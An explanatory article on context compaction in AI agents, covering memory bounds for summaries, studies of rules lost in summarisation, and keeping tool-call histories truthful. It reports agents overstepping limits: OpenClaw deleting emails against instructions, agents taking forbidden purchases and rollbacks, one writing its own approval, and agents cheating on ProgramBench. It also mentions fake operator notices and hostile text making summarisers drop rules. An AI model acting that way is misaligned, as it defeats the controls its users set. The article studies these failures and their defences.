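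Allowing the method to miss some members saves only a little more memory. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) derives the exact minimum for membership tests that make both kinds of mistake, when the set is a tiny fraction of all possible items. At a false positive rate of 1%, the formula gives 6.6 bits per member if the test never misses a member and 5.5 if it misses 10% of them. A test with no false positives needs memory per member that grows without limit as the number of possible items grows, unless it rejects everything. With a small record, therefore, only a "no" can be certain.

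### Why a security check needs the whole list

Suppose a coding agent scans a repository and records the 500 outside packages it depends on. After compaction, the user asks whether any of them appear on a list of packages with known security flaws. This is the overlap problem again. The user's list could consist of any single package, so a summary that always leads to the right answer must keep enough information to recover the full set of dependencies.

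Tirmazi and colleagues give a lower bound of N log₂(U/N) bits for recording N dependencies out of U possible packages. If there are about 4.2 million possible packages, identifying one takes 22 bits, so a list of 500 dependencies takes 11,000 bits. The lower bound for that list is about 6,500 bits, so even a perfect encoding would save at most about 40%.

A Bloom filter doesn't help much, because the chance of a false positive grows with the length of the list being checked. Suppose its false positive rate is 1% and the user's list has 100 packages, none of which the project uses. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. To bring that down to 1%, the filter would need about 19 bits per dependency, nearly as many as the 22 bits needed to identify each dependency exactly.

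The list is the only part of the conversation that the summary has to keep nearly in full. Tirmazi and colleagues warn that this may be infeasible for large repositories. But a list of 500 package names would take up only a few thousand tokens, so for many projects the scaffold could keep it word for word.

### A test of Anthropic's compaction service

Because the best possible budget for membership questions is known, Tirmazi and colleagues could measure how far a real compaction service falls short of it. They tested the service in Anthropic's Claude API, using Claude Opus 4.8. They put 15,000 web addresses from a public dataset, about 500,000 tokens, into the context and set compaction to start at 50,000 tokens, the lowest threshold the service accepts according to Anthropic's documentation page *Compaction*.

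The researchers also replaced the standard summarisation prompt. In the new prompt, they told the model that it would later have to answer only membership questions and could use whatever representation worked best. They then asked 200 questions, each in a separate request that contained only the summary. Half were about addresses in the set and half about other addresses from the same dataset. They did this with three random samples and ran a control with the full list left in the context.

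The table gives the results, along with the error their formula predicts for a Bloom filter of the same size:

| Run | Size in bits | False positives | Members missed | Total error | Bloom filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 14,300 | 4% | 97% | 50.5% | 32% |
| Sample 2 | 13,600 | 28% | 79% | 53.5% | 32% |
| Sample 3 | 14,800 | 48% | 63% | 55.5% | 31% |
| Control, full list | 7,280,000 | 0% | 4% | 2% | Near 0% |

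Always answering "no" would be wrong half the time, so the summaries were no better than guessing. In the control run, Opus 4.8 could answer the questions when it had the list, so compaction lost the information.

In its summaries, each under 2,000 characters, Opus 4.8 described the kinds of address in the set, such as fake PayPal pages and sites about Canadian hockey, and planned to guess whether an address was in the set by how typical it looked. That couldn't work, because the addresses outside the set came from the same dataset and fitted the description just as well. Copying addresses into the summary would hardly have helped either, since only about 30 of the 15,000 would have fitted.

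The prompt set no length limit, so the summaries could have been much longer. A Bloom filter of the set with a 1% false positive rate would fit into about 24,000 characters of ordinary text encoding, a small fraction of the original list's length, but Opus 4.8 wrote in one summary that the set was too large even to "hash-compress".

The comparison slightly favors the Bloom filter because it counts 8 bits per character, while a standard text encoding stores only 6. At 6 bits, the filter's error in the first run would be about 35%, still far better than 50.5%. By Guo and Li's formula, the lowest possible error at that size is about 22% for a set with no patterns to exploit. Web addresses do have patterns, so an even lower error may be possible for them.

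A fairer objection is that nobody should expect a language model to hash 15,000 addresses just by generating text. The experiment is good evidence that prose summaries preserve almost no information about which items are in a large set, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's service is worse than others. Tirmazi and colleagues suggest giving the model a tool that keeps the filter outside the context, which seems more promising than hoping for better summaries.

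The paper also presents its result as a snapshot of one service, model, and dataset. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now recommends a newer version of compaction, in which the application decides when to compact and can keep recent turns word for word. A model still summarizes the older turns, so the same lower bounds apply to them.

### Limits of the theory

The theorem limits how much information a summary must keep, but it doesn't account for computation. A lower bound rules out every shorter summary, while an upper bound only proves that a good enough summary exists. A language model may be unable to write that summary, or to work out the answer from it later. It is an open question whether a model can reliably decode something like a Bloom filter placed in its context.

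The theory also covers only a single compaction. Its lower bounds still apply to longer sessions, because later compactions can't restore what the first one left out. But the theory doesn't predict how quickly errors build up, which Tirmazi and colleagues leave as an open problem. Codex shows users a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

They also assume that whoever chooses the question hasn't seen the summary. Anthropic's service returns its summaries unencrypted, so a person with access to one could ask about exactly what it omits. Letting the questioner see the summary can only increase the budget needed. For example, a strategy that keeps random details might do well if the questioner has to guess which ones it kept, but much worse if the questioner can read the summary first.

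For coding agents, the most important assumption is probably that the answer has to come from the summary alone. That doesn't hold on benchmarks like those Salle and colleagues used, where the agent can go back to its files. But if the user gave an instruction only in conversation and the summary omits it, the agent can't recover it from those files.

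## Loss of rules when the history is summarised

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to go through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". OpenClaw started deleting emails anyway. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue describes failing to stop it from a phone and having to run to the computer running it. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and Yue concluded that this had lost the instruction.

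That explanation is plausible, but the posts don't include the summary the agent was working from. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, Yue gave the instruction while the agent was already archiving old email from other accounts, so a summary could easily have described archiving as the task. Yue had also tried to remove every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's files but may have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". The mistake is easy to make because a short test never reaches the point of compaction.

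Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b and an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens. Their scaffold compacted the history at 100,000 tokens. They continued the task five times from each of 20 summaries, with messages such as "Keep going" that never authorised a deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the rule. The agent deleted emails in 37% of sessions where the summary omitted the rule and 8% of those where it kept it. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 different summaries, but they support Yue's explanation.

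### Why a summary keeps the task and loses the rule

Scaffolds have the model summarise the history so that it can continue the task. Under the Anthropic prompt that Wang and colleagues tested, the summary should contain anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." An instruction not to delete anything yet fits none of the listed categories, and obeying it produces nothing to mention in a progress report.

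Suppose a supervisor tells the shop's agent not to refund any more headsets until someone has inspected the returned ones. A later summary might describe order 4417 as "headset broken, $80, refund next". This is accurate but omits the supervisor's instruction, so a model that receives only the summary has no reason to wait.

A rule that the user typed into the conversation may exist nowhere else, whereas an agent can often recover other lost details from its files. In ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild an existing program, the first user message forbids copying the original, using the internet and wrapping the original in new code. The files on disk show what the agent is building, but they don't record the ban on using the internet. If one summary omits the rule, later summaries normally omit it too.

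A summary can also add permissions. Woolford and Suzuki cite a study in which agents' summaries contained approvals that nobody had given, and the agents then took unauthorised actions. They also collected complaints from users whose agents, after a compaction, had acted on plans that were still awaiting approval.

### What agents do without the rule

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested how often a missing rule leads to a forbidden action. In each of nine tasks, the agent received a rule, did a long stretch of harmless work and then got a request that would break the rule. One rule prohibited purchases above $100. A program checked the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect.

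With the full history in the context, none of the seven models broke a rule. After one compaction, they broke rules 30% of the time, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Agents that had never received a rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time. The study ran 1,323 episodes across seven conditions, and the 30% figure comes from 189 of those episodes.

Chen then used another model to judge whether each summary still contained the rule. There were no violations in the 90 episodes where it did, compared with a violation rate of 38% in the 315 where it did not. These episodes cover only five of the models and include some in which hostile text encouraged the summariser to omit the rule. A second check of 81 episodes, with three models voting on each summary, gave similar violation rates of 0% and 40%.

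When GLM-5.1 was given a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time. It never did so when the rule was restored to the same summary, which is the best evidence that the omission caused the violations.

Chen calls company-specific rules "soft", such as an instruction to write emails only in English, and general safety norms "hard", such as a ban on disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations of soft rules by 50 percentage points and of hard rules by only 6. Models are already trained to refuse many harmful requests without a reminder in the context, but a particular company's rule that purchases above $100 need approval has to be in the context. A safety test made up of obviously harmful requests could therefore miss this problem almost entirely.

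Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it, using only the soft rules. The table gives the violation rates, with 15 episodes in each cell:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acted | GLM-5.1 acted | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM-5.1 appeared safe in the main test because it wrote good summaries. It broke the rules about half the time when it worked from another model's summary. The summariser had a larger effect on violations than the agent, but both mattered. With DeepSeek's summaries, the violation rate was 93% when DeepSeek was the agent and 33% when Claude was. Chen's conclusion that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent is therefore a little too strong.

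Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, examined whether compaction itself does any harm when the rule survives. They ran five models through 1,800 simulated work tasks, such as preparing a refund without transferring the money. Instead of relying on whatever a model happened to write, they supplied summaries that either kept or omitted the rule. They also varied whether the agent had a tool that could carry out the forbidden action. In the first six kinds of task, with 300 runs per cell, the violation rates were:

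| | No tool for the forbidden action | Tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the context | 0% | 9% |
| Rule omitted | 0% | 55% |

Telling the agent that the task was urgent made much less difference, raising the overall rate from 14.5% to 17.7%.

The researchers then tested agents on ten new kinds of task, each with an urgent goal, a rule missing from the context and a tool for the forbidden action. Agents broke the rule in 62% of runs, but never did so when the researchers repeated the runs with the full instructions in the context. For four of these kinds of task, the researchers also tested a summary that included the rule. Agents broke the rule in 87% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when they had the full history or the summary that included the rule.

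In one task, the operator asked the agent for a plan to restore an earlier version of a production system and told it not to carry out the plan. When the summary omitted this rule but included the objective and the statement that "a direct rollback target is available", the agent carried out the rollback. With the rule added to the summary, the same model asked the release owner for permission.

This is strong evidence that the omitted rule causes the harm, and that a summary can be safe if it keeps the rule. But some summaries came close to suggesting the forbidden action. One described accounts as "identified and ready for enforcement" when the agent was only supposed to recommend suspensions. Such wording may have raised the 62% and 87% figures. The 9% rate in the first set of tasks also shows that agents sometimes break rules that are still in the context.

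### How often summaries drop rules

Since Ying and colleagues chose what to omit, their study doesn't show how often real summaries lose rules. Wang and colleagues measured this by adding 15 rules to long histories of chats, tool use and web research. The rules covered things like sending emails, writing down a phone number and using metric units. They put each rule in the first user message of 50 histories of each kind, which gave 750 cases for each combination of history type and compaction method. They then used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the rule was still in the compacted context.

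Some of the results, as percentages of rules kept, were:

| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses, has a heading for constraints and preferences. That heading probably explains the prompt's better results on tool use and research. The GPT-5.4-mini tests used longer histories (about 220,000 tokens instead of 100,000) and fewer cases (300 instead of 750).

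The paper reports that compactors keep 17% of rules on average, but this is a poor guide to how any one scaffold will perform because the methods differed so much. The two that didn't use a language model to summarise kept almost no rules. The open-weight summarisers kept about 9% on average, and GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50%.

The chat histories were also artificial, because Wang and colleagues built each one by joining about 128 separate conversations on related topics. The rule began with "For the rest of this session", but a summariser with a few hundred words to cover all those conversations could still have treated it as unimportant. The tool-use histories each combined about seven sessions, and the research histories were unbroken.

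Rules that appeared later in the history were much more likely to be kept. On tool-use histories, gpt-oss with the Pi prompt kept 36% of rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message. Retention was also higher for shorter histories, reaching about 90% at 10,000 tokens. The summaries were almost the same length in every case, so a longer history left less room for each detail. Calling a rule "important" raised retention from 24% to 38% in one comparison. Repeating it in several messages also helped, but the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions.

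To test rules that people had written for real work, the researchers took 126 from GitHub issues, which describe bugs or requested changes. No method kept more than 28.6% of the rules.

Salle and colleagues studied summaries that stronger models wrote during their own work. On ProgramBench, they counted how many of the three rules were missing from each summary:

| Model | Average number of rules missing | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
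|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

Rules were lost even though the summarisation prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, so a general request like this is not enough to preserve them. A researcher judged 110 of the cases without seeing the automatic judgements and mostly agreed with them. Where they differed, the automatic judge had usually counted a missing rule as present, so the true losses may be slightly higher.

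On average, the first summary in a run omitted about 0.9 rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7. Some of this increase may come from the mix of models. GPT-5.3-Codex summarised its history far more often than Claude Opus 4.6, so it probably accounts for a larger share of the later summaries, and it lost more rules throughout.

Salle and colleagues also extracted 269 instructions from 44 real sessions between users and coding agents. The next summary dropped 19% of them. The loss was 6% for descriptions of what to build, 36% for instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37% for limits on what the agent could change. A second judge from another company put the overall loss at 24.5% but found the same broad pattern.

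### Why the loss rates differ so much

Chen's main result is a rate of violations, whereas the other two studies mostly count missing rules. Converting everything to the share of rules lost makes the studies easier to compare:

| Rules and histories | Summariser | Rules lost |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, rules added to long histories | Open-weight models | 64% to 100% |
| Wang and colleagues, the same at 220,000 tokens | GPT-5.4-mini | 2% to 93% |
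| Wang and colleagues, GitHub issues | Open-weight models | 71% to 79% |
| Chen, nine invented tasks | Five models | 78% |
| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench | GPT-5.3-Codex | 91% |
| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench | GPT-5.4 | 59% |
| Salle and colleagues, ProgramBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 17% |
| Salle and colleagues, real coding sessions | Models used in Claude Code | 19% |

The low rate in real sessions is partly due to what the researchers counted as an instruction. More than a third of the 269 instructions described a feature, which a summary needs to include anyway for the work to continue. The loss rates for instructions about working methods (36%) and limits (37%) are a fairer comparison with the other studies.

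Summary length also affects whether a rule is kept. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Wang and colleagues' compacted contexts averaged 1/182 of the length of the original history. A scaffold that allows longer summaries should lose fewer rules, though it will have to compact more often.

Results also vary by model. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex performed very differently with the same scaffold and prompt. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. But general ability isn't a reliable guide to how well a model preserves rules in its summaries. In Chen's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6's summaries led to far more violations than GLM-5.1's.

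The real sessions are probably the best guide for someone using a strong coding agent today. They suggest that a single compaction drops roughly one in three instructions about working methods or limits. That estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 44 sessions, with 39 instructions about working methods.

### Did the missing rules lead to cheating?

On ProgramBench, agents sometimes cheated by downloading the original program's source code or by writing a wrapper around the original. In 10 of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs with a violation, the cheating began before the first compaction, when the rules were still in the context, so the loss of the rules cannot explain most of that model's cases.

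Salle and colleagues apply this finding to all their runs in the main text, but their appendix reports different results for the other two models. Only one of 11 GPT-5.4 runs and none of 10 GPT-5.3-Codex runs broke a rule before the first compaction. Most later violations followed a summary that had dropped the relevant rule. However, these models' summaries dropped most rules most of the time, so a violation would often have followed such a summary by coincidence.

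For a better test, the researchers excluded runs in which the agent had cheated before the first compaction. After each compaction, they checked whether the agent broke each rule before the next one. Agents broke 23 of 3,940 dropped rules (0.6%) and 3 of 1,040 rules that the summary had kept (0.3%). In the real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of 137 preserved ones (19%). The rate was higher for dropped rules in both comparisons, as expected, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

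These results don't contradict those of Chen or Ying and colleagues, whose tasks always led to a request or a tool that would break the rule. In ordinary work, a rule may never come up again after a summary drops it. The risk depends on how often an agent loses a rule and then has both a reason and the means to break it. The experiments with invented tasks measure what agents do in that situation but not how often it arises.

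### Keeping rules in the system message

Many scaffolds compact the conversation but leave the system message alone. Chen delivered the same soft rules in four ways and measured how much compaction increased violations. The increase was 50 points for rules in a user message, 45 for a stored memory, 33 for a tool result and zero for the system message.

This works well for rules that the developer knows in advance, such as the shop's refund limit. It would not have helped Yue, who gave the instruction mid-session. A scaffold could add new rules to the system message as they arrive, but it would have to detect them, and changing the start of the context would invalidate the prompt cache.

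A rule can also lose influence while it is still in the context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested 12 models with rules in the system prompt. Mistral Large 3 followed prohibitions 73% of the time at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth, while its compliance with rules that required an action stayed at 100%. A monitoring system that checked only for required actions would therefore have shown no problem.

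Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect with rules in the first user message. In one test on six of their rules, gpt-oss-120b followed the rule 73% of the time when the context held the full history, and 99.7% of the time when the rule came right after a summary, close to the new request.

### Re-inserting rules after each compaction

The scaffold can instead store the rules outside the history and add them word for word after every compaction. Chen calls this "constraint pinning". It reduced violations from 30% to 0% across the seven models and added only about 47 tokens. Agents completed 99% of permitted requests, such as purchases below the limit, so the repeated rule didn't make them refuse too often. Gamage likewise found that repeating the rules early enough restored compliance.

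In the inbox experiment, restating the rule reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote its own approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. Chen's agents made a single decision after compaction, while the inbox agent could make many more over another long stretch of context. The scaffold restated the rule only once, so repeating it during the work might have helped.

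Re-insertion also depends on an up-to-date list of rules. If Yue had reviewed the suggestions and approved them, a scaffold that kept adding "don't action until I tell you to" would have given the agent contradictory instructions. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) found that a small model often resumed following requirements that the user had withdrawn, especially when there were many of them. Keeping a list of only the current requirements prevented this in the study's programming tasks. Adding a one-sentence note that a requirement no longer applied also helped.

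A model may also break a rule when someone falsely claims that the rule has changed. Chen placed a fake operator's notice in the recent part of the history, and violations rose from 0% to 17% despite the pinned rule. Labelling the rule as impossible to override reduced violations to 10%. An attacker who can add text to the history may also be able to make a summariser drop a rule.

### Extracting rules separately

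A spoken rule has to be identified before the scaffold can re-insert it. The simplest approach is to instruct the summariser to preserve every lasting instruction. Wang and colleagues found that this raised retention on the chat histories from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, though most rules were still lost.

The paper's better solution was to have a second, smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, keep a list of the rules. After each user message, this model checks for instructions that should apply to later turns and adds any new ones to the list. At compaction, the scaffold puts the list after the summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the rules, depending on the kind of history, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Processing a whole history took at most 13 seconds.

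This probably works because the extractor reads one short message at a time and doesn't have to weigh the rule against 100,000 tokens of other material. But the test was fairly easy, because the rules began with "For the rest of this session", which makes it obvious that they should last. Yue's instruction had no such phrase, and the extractor is instructed to discard uncertain cases.

The extractor was weakest on rules about actions, such as not sending emails without approval. It missed 12% of these on average and 17% in chats. It reads only the user's messages, so it would miss a policy in a file or tool result. It also has no way to remove a rule once it has added it to the list. Wang and colleagues measured how many real rules it caught, but not how often it turned a one-off request into a permanent rule.

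A scaffold can avoid the extraction problem by keeping all the user's messages word for word, as Woolford and Suzuki's compaction method does. This preserves the original rules and any later withdrawals of them. It suits coding sessions, where tool results usually take up most of the history, but it saves much less space in a long chat. The model still has to find the relevant rule among the other messages.

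### Enforcing rules in code

The remaining option is to make the forbidden action impossible. Ying and colleagues recorded no violations when agents had no tool for the forbidden action, even with the rule missing from the context. That result follows from how they defined a violation, but the approach works for the same reason, since an agent cannot take an action it has no means to perform. The shop's middleware can block a $150 refund whatever the summary contains.

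All 26 violations in Salle and colleagues' ProgramBench test of dropped and kept rules involved using the internet. Disconnecting the agent's container from the internet would have been an easy way to prevent them, whether or not the agent remembered the rules.

Code can only enforce a rule that someone has written as a precise check. The middleware contains the $100 limit, but the supervisor's instruction about headsets is only in the conversation, so the middleware would allow the $80 refund unless somebody added a check for headsets. Other rules, such as preferring primary sources, are hard to turn into a check.

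The check also has to cover every way of performing the action. Yue's screenshots show OpenClaw managing the inbox by running commands on the computer, including a loop to clear out everything old. Requiring confirmation in a dedicated `delete_email` tool would not have stopped those commands. A safer design would give the agent read-only access to the inbox until the user approves the deletions through a separate button, so that the permission doesn't depend on text in the model's context.

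## Keeping the history in step with executed actions

Middleware that can block a refund can also change its amount. If it does, the message history may still contain the amount the model requested instead of the amount the shop paid, and the model will use the wrong amount on every later call.

### Five versions of one action

Suppose the shop has changed its middleware to lower excessive refunds instead of blocking them. A customer bought ten phone cases at $40 each, and one arrived cracked. The model outputs a call to refund $400, the price of the whole order, and a supervisor approves it without checking the amount. The middleware compares the call with the damage report, lowers the amount to $40 and passes the call on. The tool server pays $40 and returns "Refund issued".

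There are now five versions of the same action:

| Version | Where it comes from | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | The model's tool call | $400 |
| Approved | The supervisor | $400 |
| Executed | The tool server | $40 |
| Recorded | The log of the run | $400, with a note of the change to $40 |
| Shown to the model later | The message history | $400, followed by "Refund issued" |

The model tells the customer that $400 is on its way. A week later the customer complains that only $40 arrived. The model's context contains a $400 refund and a confirmation, but not the log with the correct amount, so the model might blame the bank or refund the "missing" $360.

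If the model requests a $400 refund but the shop pays $40, it is better to leave the call in the history unchanged and explain the difference in the result, for example "Refunded $40, not $400, because the damage report covers one item." If the middleware rewrote the call to $40, the context would match the payment, but it would contain a call that the model never generated and no hint that $400 was wrong. For payments, rejecting the $400 call is safer than either option, because the model then has to request $40 itself and the supervisor approves the amount that the shop will pay.

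Developers can create the same mismatch with Anthropic's toolkit for building agents. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* describes an "approve with changes" option, in which the application edits a tool call before running it. Claude receives the result but "isn't told you changed anything". In the page's example, the application replaces the folder `/tmp` in a command with `/tmp/sandbox` as a precaution. If the command creates a file and its output doesn't include the path, Claude will probably tell the user that the file is in `/tmp`. According to Anthropic, scripts attached to tool calls can also modify calls that a permission rule has already allowed, so the executed call can differ from the approved one.

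### Valid histories and true histories

A history agrees with the executed actions if it meets four conditions:

- Every tool call has exactly one result, with a matching identifier.
- The arguments in the call are the ones the tool ran with, or the result states the difference.
- The calls and results are in the right order.
- Every effect on the world has a call and a result that report it.

In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) draws on building one desktop agent and trying ten others to turn similar conditions into rules that developers can test. Many of the problems come from calls that run in parallel. If the scaffold assigns each incoming result to the oldest open call, it marks the wrong call as finished whenever a later call finishes first. If the scaffold retries a response and the new response reuses an old identifier, one call can end up with two results. Joshi's rules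 require the scaffold to match results to calls by identifier and store them in the order of the calls.

Software can check from the message list alone whether tool calls and results are paired correctly, and some model providers reject a request that fails this check. But software can't tell from the list whether a tool ran with arguments other than those recorded, or whether an effect is missing. So a history can be valid in form but false, like the one with the $400 refund. Developers have a stronger incentive to fix invalid histories, because only those stop the agent with an error.

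### How calls and results come apart

A tool call has no result if the user interrupts the tool or the scaffold crashes while waiting. Compaction can also leave a result without its call. *Contextual Memory Virtualisation* (2026) reports that built-in compaction often does this, and the provider then rejects the request. The paper's tool for trimming agent sessions prevents the error by silently discarding the leftover result. If that result confirmed a refund, the model loses its evidence of the payment unless the summary mentions it.

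Some software never saves tool calls to the history. *What the Agent Drops*, by tom, describes a bug in `mcp-use-ts`, a library for agents that use tools. The library saved the final answer to the history but left out the tool calls behind it. The blog's writer is itself an AI agent, so this is a minor source. With such a bug, the shop's history would contain "Your refund is on its way" but no record of the refund call. The model could not check the amount, and the history would give it an example of announcing a refund without calling a tool.

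Faults like these rarely appear in bug reports. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) attributes only six of 409 bugs to mistakes in managing the conversation history, such as missing messages or wrong roles. That count may be low, because people report the errors they notice, and a false history in the correct format may produce no error.

### Repairs in real frameworks

LangChain's toolkit includes middleware that repairs unmatched tool calls and results. According to LangChain's *createPatchToolCallsMiddleware*, the middleware adds an artificial cancellation message for each call without a result and removes each result without a call, because providers such as Google Gemini reject requests in which the numbers of calls and results don't match. The repaired history is valid, but it is accurate only if the unanswered calls had no effect.

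Eino, a Go framework, has a similar repair for tool calls that have no result. By default, it inserts a message that the call "was canceled - another message came in before it could be completed". CloudWeGo's documentation page *PatchToolCalls* lists results lost from a restored session as one cause of unanswered calls. In that case the tool may have finished its work, which would make the message false. Even when a customer does interrupt, the tool server may already be making the payment. Eino saves the inserted message in the agent's state, so the model keeps receiving it.

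Developers can replace the default message with their own function. The function receives the tool's name and the call's identifier, which would be enough to look up the real outcome in a log. CloudWeGo's sample function returns a message that the tool's execution "was skipped", without looking anything up.

Other software deletes unanswered calls. When the agent Zeph restores a conversation, its *persistence.rs* code (Andrei G, 2026) removes calls without results and results without calls. It logs a warning for developers but adds nothing to the context, so after an interrupted refund the model would see only the customer's complaint. This is arguably worse than a false cancellation, which at least shows the model that there was an earlier attempt it could check.

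Middleware can also repair the call itself. *RepairAgent* (Bouzenia, Devanbu and Pradel, 2024) describes a bug-fixing agent built on GPT-3.5, which sometimes got tool names and arguments wrong. The agent's middleware first looked for a tool whose name contained the name the model gave, or was contained in it, and then for one with nearly the same spelling. It matched argument names in the same way and could replace an invalid value, such as a file path, with a valid one. If it found no match or several, it reported the problem to the model.

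RepairAgent's next prompt included the last *executed* command and its result, so the model received the call that ran and not its own faulty version. The history therefore recorded the action accurately but didn't mention the correction. Wrong guesses did little harm, because the tools ran in isolation and the editing tool reversed any patch that failed the tests. In the shop, though, replacing an invalid order number with a valid one could send a refund to a stranger. Joshi's stricter rule allows a repair only if the call has exactly one possible reading.

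*ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed to catch mistakes before an action runs. Whenever the main agent proposes an action that would change something, a second agent compares it with the evidence so far and can look up missing facts. If it rejects the action, the scaffold removes the rejected attempt from the history and adds the conflicting evidence, and the main agent tries again. With GPT-5-mini, the whole method raised completion of the harder tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday apps, from 42.0% to 62.6%. This result doesn't isolate the effect of removing rejected attempts.

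Removing a rejected action from the history keeps the history accurate, since the action never ran. It also keeps the model from later mistaking the attempt for a completed action. But the history no longer shows the attempt, so developers who want to study rejected actions need a separate record.

### A refund paid twice

A false cancellation can cost real money. Suppose the customer with the broken headset is due $80, and the connection fails at the worst moment:

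| Event | Total refunded | What the history contains |
|---|---|---|
| The model outputs a call to refund $80 | $0 | The call |
| The tool server pays, but the confirmation never arrives | $80 | The call, with no result |
| The customer asks for news, and the framework repairs the history | $80 | The call and a result that it was cancelled |
| The model outputs a second call, and the tool server pays again | $160 | A cancelled refund and a completed one |

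The repaired history is valid, and a model that relies on it has good reason to issue the refund again. The model then tells the customer that $80 is on its way, which the history supports. A truthful placeholder would be "The outcome is unknown. Check the order's refunds before trying again."

Joshi found a related fault in the desktop agent. The agent reported that a command with a three-second limit had timed out, but the command kept running and finished.

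### What agents do after a timeout

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how agents handle uncertain outcomes. Li built LIMBO, a sandbox with six simulated services such as billing and email, and ran nine models on tasks in which a chosen request went wrong. Li instructed the models to make every action happen exactly once. A ledger recorded every effect, so the grading didn't depend on a model's judgement.

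For the six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the share of runs with a duplicate action depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The service acted but returned a server error | 8% |
| The request timed out, and the service acted on it later | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

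These models usually checked whether the action had already happened before they retried it. That works when the action succeeded and only the reply was lost. If the service is slow, the check finds nothing because the first request is still pending, so the model retries and both requests go through. Two weaker models duplicated actions in 18% of runs even when only the reply was lost.

Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem of slow requests. Suppose a refund request times out. Either the service never received it, or the service will pay in ten minutes. Until it pays, every check returns the same result in both cases. An agent that retries after five minutes in the first case will therefore also retry in the second, where the customer gets two refunds. An agent that never retries leaves the customer without a refund in the first case.

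The agent can avoid this only if it knows the longest possible delay. If a request can take at most Δ seconds, and its effect takes λ seconds to appear in the service's records, the agent has to wait Δ + λ seconds after sending the request before it checks. In LIMBO, a policy that assumed a two-minute limit succeeded 99% of the time when every delay was 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a policy that assumed a one-hour limit succeeded only 84% of the time.

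The models made fewer duplicates when they had no way to look up past actions, at a rate of 13% compared with around 30% for comparable actions with a lookup. Without a lookup, they usually asked a human operator, who could find out what had happened, but when they had one they relied on its results even when they were out of date.

LIMBO's services are simulated, and each of these percentages assumes that a fault has occurred, so the figures don't show how often agents make duplicate payments in practice. The instruction to act exactly once also reduced duplicates. Without it, they rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check can resolve.

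Retries by other software are harder for the model to handle. Many client libraries automatically resend a request that fails. When Li added such retries below the model, the share of runs in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The software repeats the payment before the model receives any response, so the history shows one call even though the payment was made twice.

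### Idempotency keys

An action is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting an order's status to "refunded" is idempotent, but paying out $80 is not. An idempotency key makes the second kind of action safe to repeat. The client attaches a unique identifier to the request, and if the service receives the same identifier again, it returns the original result without acting again. The shop's agent could then resend the $80 refund request with the same key until it got a reply.

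When Li let every action in LIMBO accept a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The models attached keys in 98% of runs with a fault. In the slow-request tests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. Of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, 68% produced duplicates. The other duplicates came from two retries for which the model generated a new key.

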